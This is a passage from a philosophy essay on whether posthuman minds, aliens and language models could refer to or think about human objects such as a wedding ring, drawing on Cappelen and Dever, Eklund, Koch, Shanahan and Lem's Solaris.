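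Here we at least know the machine is sorting things into a category. They also imagine a mapmaking machine that keeps redesigning its own maps. After enough changes, a map might mix distances with dates and political ties, and use symbols that mean something only in combination. The ring might then affect the whole map without having a mark of its own, so we couldn't check whether a mark follows the ring from room to room.

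Translation fails in such cases because it needs the same content on both sides. One alternative, called bridging, is to find a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one. Someone who shouts "Ouch!" expresses pain, and someone who says "I am in pain" reports it. The two don't mean the same thing, but treating one as the other works well enough in practice. Suppose a posthuman never reports that a ring is missing, but sends out a signal that expresses a need to have it back. We could treat the signal as a report that the ring is missing, and we would know what to look for.

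We could also try to acquire the alien content ourselves, an approach called integration. If the machine has a red light that flashes for the factor behind the early deaths, we could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has whatever feature makes the red light flash". This is easy but gives us little more than a label. It would be better if "gloobish" meant the feature itself, just as a patient's word "arthritis" means arthritis and not "whatever doctors call arthritis".

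A posthuman would have the same choice with our words. It could easily introduce a term for whatever humans call a wedding ring. But to share our content by deferring to us, it might also have to respect us, because deferring may involve thinking that we know more about the subject. A posthuman could reasonably think that humans know very little, though it might make an exception for what counts as a wedding ring, since that is largely up to us.

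### What content is for

Cappelen and Dever argue that externalism is true of human languages partly because of how humans behave. We treat "Gödel" as the name of the man at the start of the chain of uses Kripke describes, and we accept correction from experts. If we ignored the history of our names and refused to be corrected, a different theory of reference would be true of us.

One possible explanation is that we use names to pass on information about distant things that we track badly. People see a small part of the world, forget much of it, and rely on reports from others who saw a different part. A causal chain keeps all the reports about one man together, even if some are false.

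Some posthumans may not have this problem. Suppose a million of them share a complete and constantly updated record of a town, and let each label refer to whatever fits its entry at the moment. For one woman in the town, a label has the entry "the ring she wears". If a jeweller gives her back the wrong ring, the label switches to the new ring at once, and the posthumans never make the mistake her friends would make. A label like this works as a description, so it doesn't let them think about the old ring in particular. But they could open a separate entry for that ring if they wanted to find it.

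Only some facts can give a thing content. In another example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. A friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and doesn't take part in any conventions. Alex replies that rocks get their content differently from people, and that this one gets its content from a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left side.

Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing it with a recession. A society without money could have a recession if barter slowed down, but not if everyone needed a haircut, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, whatever gives a state its content has to suit what content is for. In humans, content helps us explain what people do and judge whether they have reasoned well.

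They apply this idea to an imaginary machine that engineers designed to guide the world economy. Its outputs seem to correspond to probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. The machine doesn't act or form beliefs as people do, but we can judge how well it guides the economy. If we can best make sense of its performance by treating these distributions as the contents of its outputs, we have a reason to call them contents.

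A posthuman's state could pass the same test. Suppose only a strange set of facts about magnetic fields connects the state with the ring. If assuming that the state is about the ring explains why the posthuman opens the right drawer, those facts may well give the state its content. Otherwise, they are no better a candidate for fixing its content than the quartz crystals are.

But a mind might have nothing like action or reasoning. In that case, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what action and reasoning are for, and looking for something in the mind that plays a similar part. If that fails, we can go up another level, and they see no limit in principle to how often we can do this. In practice the method must get weaker, because each level compares the two minds more generally, and a general enough comparison would fit the rock as well.

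### The ocean in *Solaris*

Wittgenstein said that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever are fairly optimistic about lions, which seem a lot like us in the ways that matter. A harder case is the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, a single living thing that covers most of a planet. It has no obvious goals and no obvious mental states that track the world. Cappelen and Dever mention it only briefly, but the novel gives enough detail to try out their proposal.

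The planet circles two suns and should have an unstable orbit, but the ocean seems to keep it steady. If so, some state of the ocean must vary with the positions of the suns, and the planet would drift if that state varied wrongly. The state is arguably about the suns, though a sceptic could point out that the same argument applies to a thermostat and the temperature of a room.

It is harder to tell whether the ocean thinks about human things. It sends the scientists visitors modelled on people they remember, including the narrator's dead wife. Her dress has buttons but doesn't open, so he has to cut it. The ocean seems to have copied how the dress looked without understanding what buttons are for, unless the narrator's memory of the dress was incomplete.

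Suppose she had also been wearing a wedding ring. The copied ring wouldn't show that the ocean was thinking about a ring, because wet sand can also copy a ring's shape. When the narrator sends his visitor away in a rocket, another arrives. That looks more purposeful, but a lizard grows a new tail without thinking about tails. It would be better evidence if he complained that the ring was the wrong one and the next visitor wore the right one. Nothing like this happens, and the scientists never find out what purpose the visitors serve, if any. With the proposal, they would know what to look for, but they couldn't tell from the evidence they have whether the ocean thinks about rings.

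### Languages that may not refer

In a simple sentence such as "The ring is gold", we name an object and say something about it. Philosophers usually describe the world in a similar way, as objects that have properties and stand in relations. In *Alien Structure*, Eklund (2024) asks whether there could be languages with quite different semantic tools, and whether one of them might describe reality better than ours do.

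Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, counts a language as alien relative to another if it has added elements that make it structurally different, such as a new category of expression or a new way of combining expressions. A new word for a new metal wouldn't be enough. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* describes a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no word for the moon but has a verb, "to moon". Instead of saying that the moon rose above the river, its speakers say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". That is strange, but it doesn't make the language alien in Eklund's sense, because we already have verbs.

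Speakers of Borges's language could easily talk about the ring. One of them might say "goldly beside the sink it ringed", and another could go to the sink and pick it up. To distinguish the ring from a perfect copy, they would need a way to say that today's ringing continues yesterday's, and they could presumably find one.

A language might not use truth either. Cappelen and Dever mention contents that only constrain probabilities. For example, a signal might be an instruction to treat the ring as twice as likely to be in the drawer as in the sink. The signal isn't true or false, because it doesn't specify where the ring is. But it is good advice if the ring is in the drawer and bad advice if the ring is in the sink, so it is still about the ring.

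We can't give an English example of a language that English can't capture, but we can ask what its speakers would do with it. Suppose they use it to find the ring, guard it and return it to its owner, and they aren't fooled by copies. It would be natural to say that they were communicating about the ring, even if none of their expressions referred to it. "Heat gently, stir and serve" is about soup, though no word in it refers to soup. If they did nothing with the ring, we wouldn't have this reason to say they were communicating about it.

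Eklund also raises the possibility that familiar and alien languages describe the world equally well. In that case, posthumans who spoke an alien language could describe the same kitchen we do. If their language described it better, "ring" might be a crude word by their standards, but they could still work out what we use it for.

### Names in a machine's output

If a random letter generator happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", it hasn't said anything about Kripke. By contrast, Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that many of the words language models produce refer to the same things as ours, even though he assumes that the models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that we do.

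Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued against this sort of optimism. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that listens in on people on land until it can use the word "coconut" exactly as they do. In their view, it wouldn't know what the word means, because it can't connect the word with coconuts. Koch answers that reference requires less than this, since on Kripke's account speakers can refer to people they have never met and couldn't recognise.

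Kripke requires speakers to intend to keep a name's reference, which a model without mental states can't do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* quotes Koch, who says that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because engineers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts.

The essay that quotes him disagrees, arguing that the training texts provide only data about which words are likely to follow which. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what Kant meant doesn't matter. On this view, a model's names don't continue any human chain. They refer because the designers built the model to produce true answers, much as a thermostat's display can be true even though the thermostat has no intentions.

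The comparison with counting is weak. If Kant had written about cooking but used "and" equally often, the count would be the same. But if everyone had written that Gödel was a cook, a model trained on their texts would answer questions about Gödel differently. How the model uses his name depends on what people wrote about him, which depended partly on Gödel himself. Whether this is the right sort of dependence is still open, but a count preserves less.

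Reference might also come from the people who use a machine. *Making AI Intelligible* describes an imaginary program that gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever recall suggesting that we connect the content of such outputs with what users can learn from them, not with anything the program knows.

These views could disagree about a machine that outlives everyone who knew it. Suppose it prints a line every morning saying where the wedding ring is. If the line got its reference from the training texts or the designers, it can still be about the ring, but if it got its reference from the users, it is unclear what the line is about once nobody reads it. Even on Koch's view, the machine need not be thinking about the ring, because he is discussing what words refer to, not what a speaker has in mind. A note on the fridge can also refer to the ring,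 though the note has no thoughts.

### Distinctions that nobody has named

*Xeno-Interpretability* makes the bolder suggestion that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. It calls these xeno-representations. The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, the same internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. We might say all of these overturn an expectation, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact.

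Part of the case is mathematical:

1. Every description that people can write down is finite, and we could number all the finite descriptions one by one.
2. If a model had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be too many ways of dividing those states into two groups to number in this way.
3. So some of the divisions would have no description.

A real computer has only finitely many states, but the number of divisions still grows very quickly with the number of states. *N* states have 2^*N* divisions, so ten states have 1,024, and 300 states have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

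The argument is sound but reveals little about what models represent, since it applies equally to the states of a human brain or a bucket of water. The paper accepts that most of these divisions have no meaning in the model and that only experiments could show whether a model uses any that we can't understand. Besides, if a finite program makes a distinction, the program is a description of it, though it may be far too long for anyone to learn anything from it.

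The paper also proposes a way to look for such content. Researchers would find a recurring internal pattern, strengthen or suppress it, and compare the results with those of random changes of similar size. They would repeat the test on new data and only then ask whether a human concept fits. The paper notes that researchers usually start from a human concept such as truthfulness and search for it, so it is unsurprising that they find familiar concepts.

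If such a test succeeded, it would show that a model relies on something we have no name for yet. Showing that we could never understand it would be much harder. People had no concept of an electric field until physicists developed one, and "gloobish" might likewise start as a label for a pattern and become a concept that schoolchildren learn.

### Why extra concepts need not replace ours

*Xeno-Interpretability* defines xeno-representations as the representations in a model that humans cannot interpret. Even if they exist, a mind that has them may also have human concepts. The paper takes no position on whether models capture every distinction that humans make.

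Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue. English speakers who learn them can still call both colours blue. A posthuman might likewise divide rings into forty kinds that we can't tell apart and still think of them all as rings. It would have to know which of its kinds to group together, and for *wedding ring* that might require some understanding of marriage. But having the forty kinds wouldn't prevent it from learning this. Eklund's alien languages also differ from ours by adding something, so one of them could include all of English.

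New concepts could push out old ones if a mind had limited room or stopped practising with the old ones. The paper describes a more specific way this could happen, citing work by Lee, Cho and Kiela on agents that had learned to communicate in human language. When the researchers trained these agents further with a reward that depended only on a task, the agents' language remained useful to them but drifted away from ordinary human use unless additional constraints prevented this.

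A group of posthumans that rewarded one another only for moving cooling water quickly might lose the word "wedding". The reward would cause this loss, and could do so even in a group that never gained a new concept. If the posthumans also had to return lost property, they would have a reason to keep a word for rings.

### Minds that nobody could meet

All these methods require humans to interact with the other mind. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, considers minds for which that may be impossible. He argues that whether we can sensibly call something conscious depends on whether we could "engineer an encounter" with it in a shared world. We can do this with an octopus, for example, by putting on diving gear and offering it an object.

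His stranger example is a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that its internal heat follows the pattern of a computation, and that one part of the computation simulates a world of objects while another part controls one of those objects. Engineers then add an object they can control to the simulated world, so they can approach the agent in the cube, get in its way and see what it does.

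Suppose something behaves in a very complex way that nobody can make sense of, and we can't even conceive of sharing a world of objects with it. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* argues that the word "conscious" has no application here, because it gets its use from our life together. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether the thing is conscious that we could fail to discover.

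Shanahan says something similar about belief, though not about reference. He thinks we should be wary of attributing beliefs to a simple chatbot because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. If the phrase "thinking about the ring" also depends for its use on a world in which people point at rings and hand them to one another, it may not apply to a mind that doesn't share such a world with us.

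This would rule out few of the posthumans discussed so far. Uploads pass his test because we could download them again, and people can visit a virtual kitchen with a headset. A mind that watches the ring on the table shares at least one object with its owner. Speed is a more serious obstacle, and he admits that his story about the cube assumes its makers lived at roughly our pace. If a mind took ten thousand years to reach for the ring, nobody in the kitchen would notice it moving. But people who kept careful records for long enough might find out what it was reaching for.
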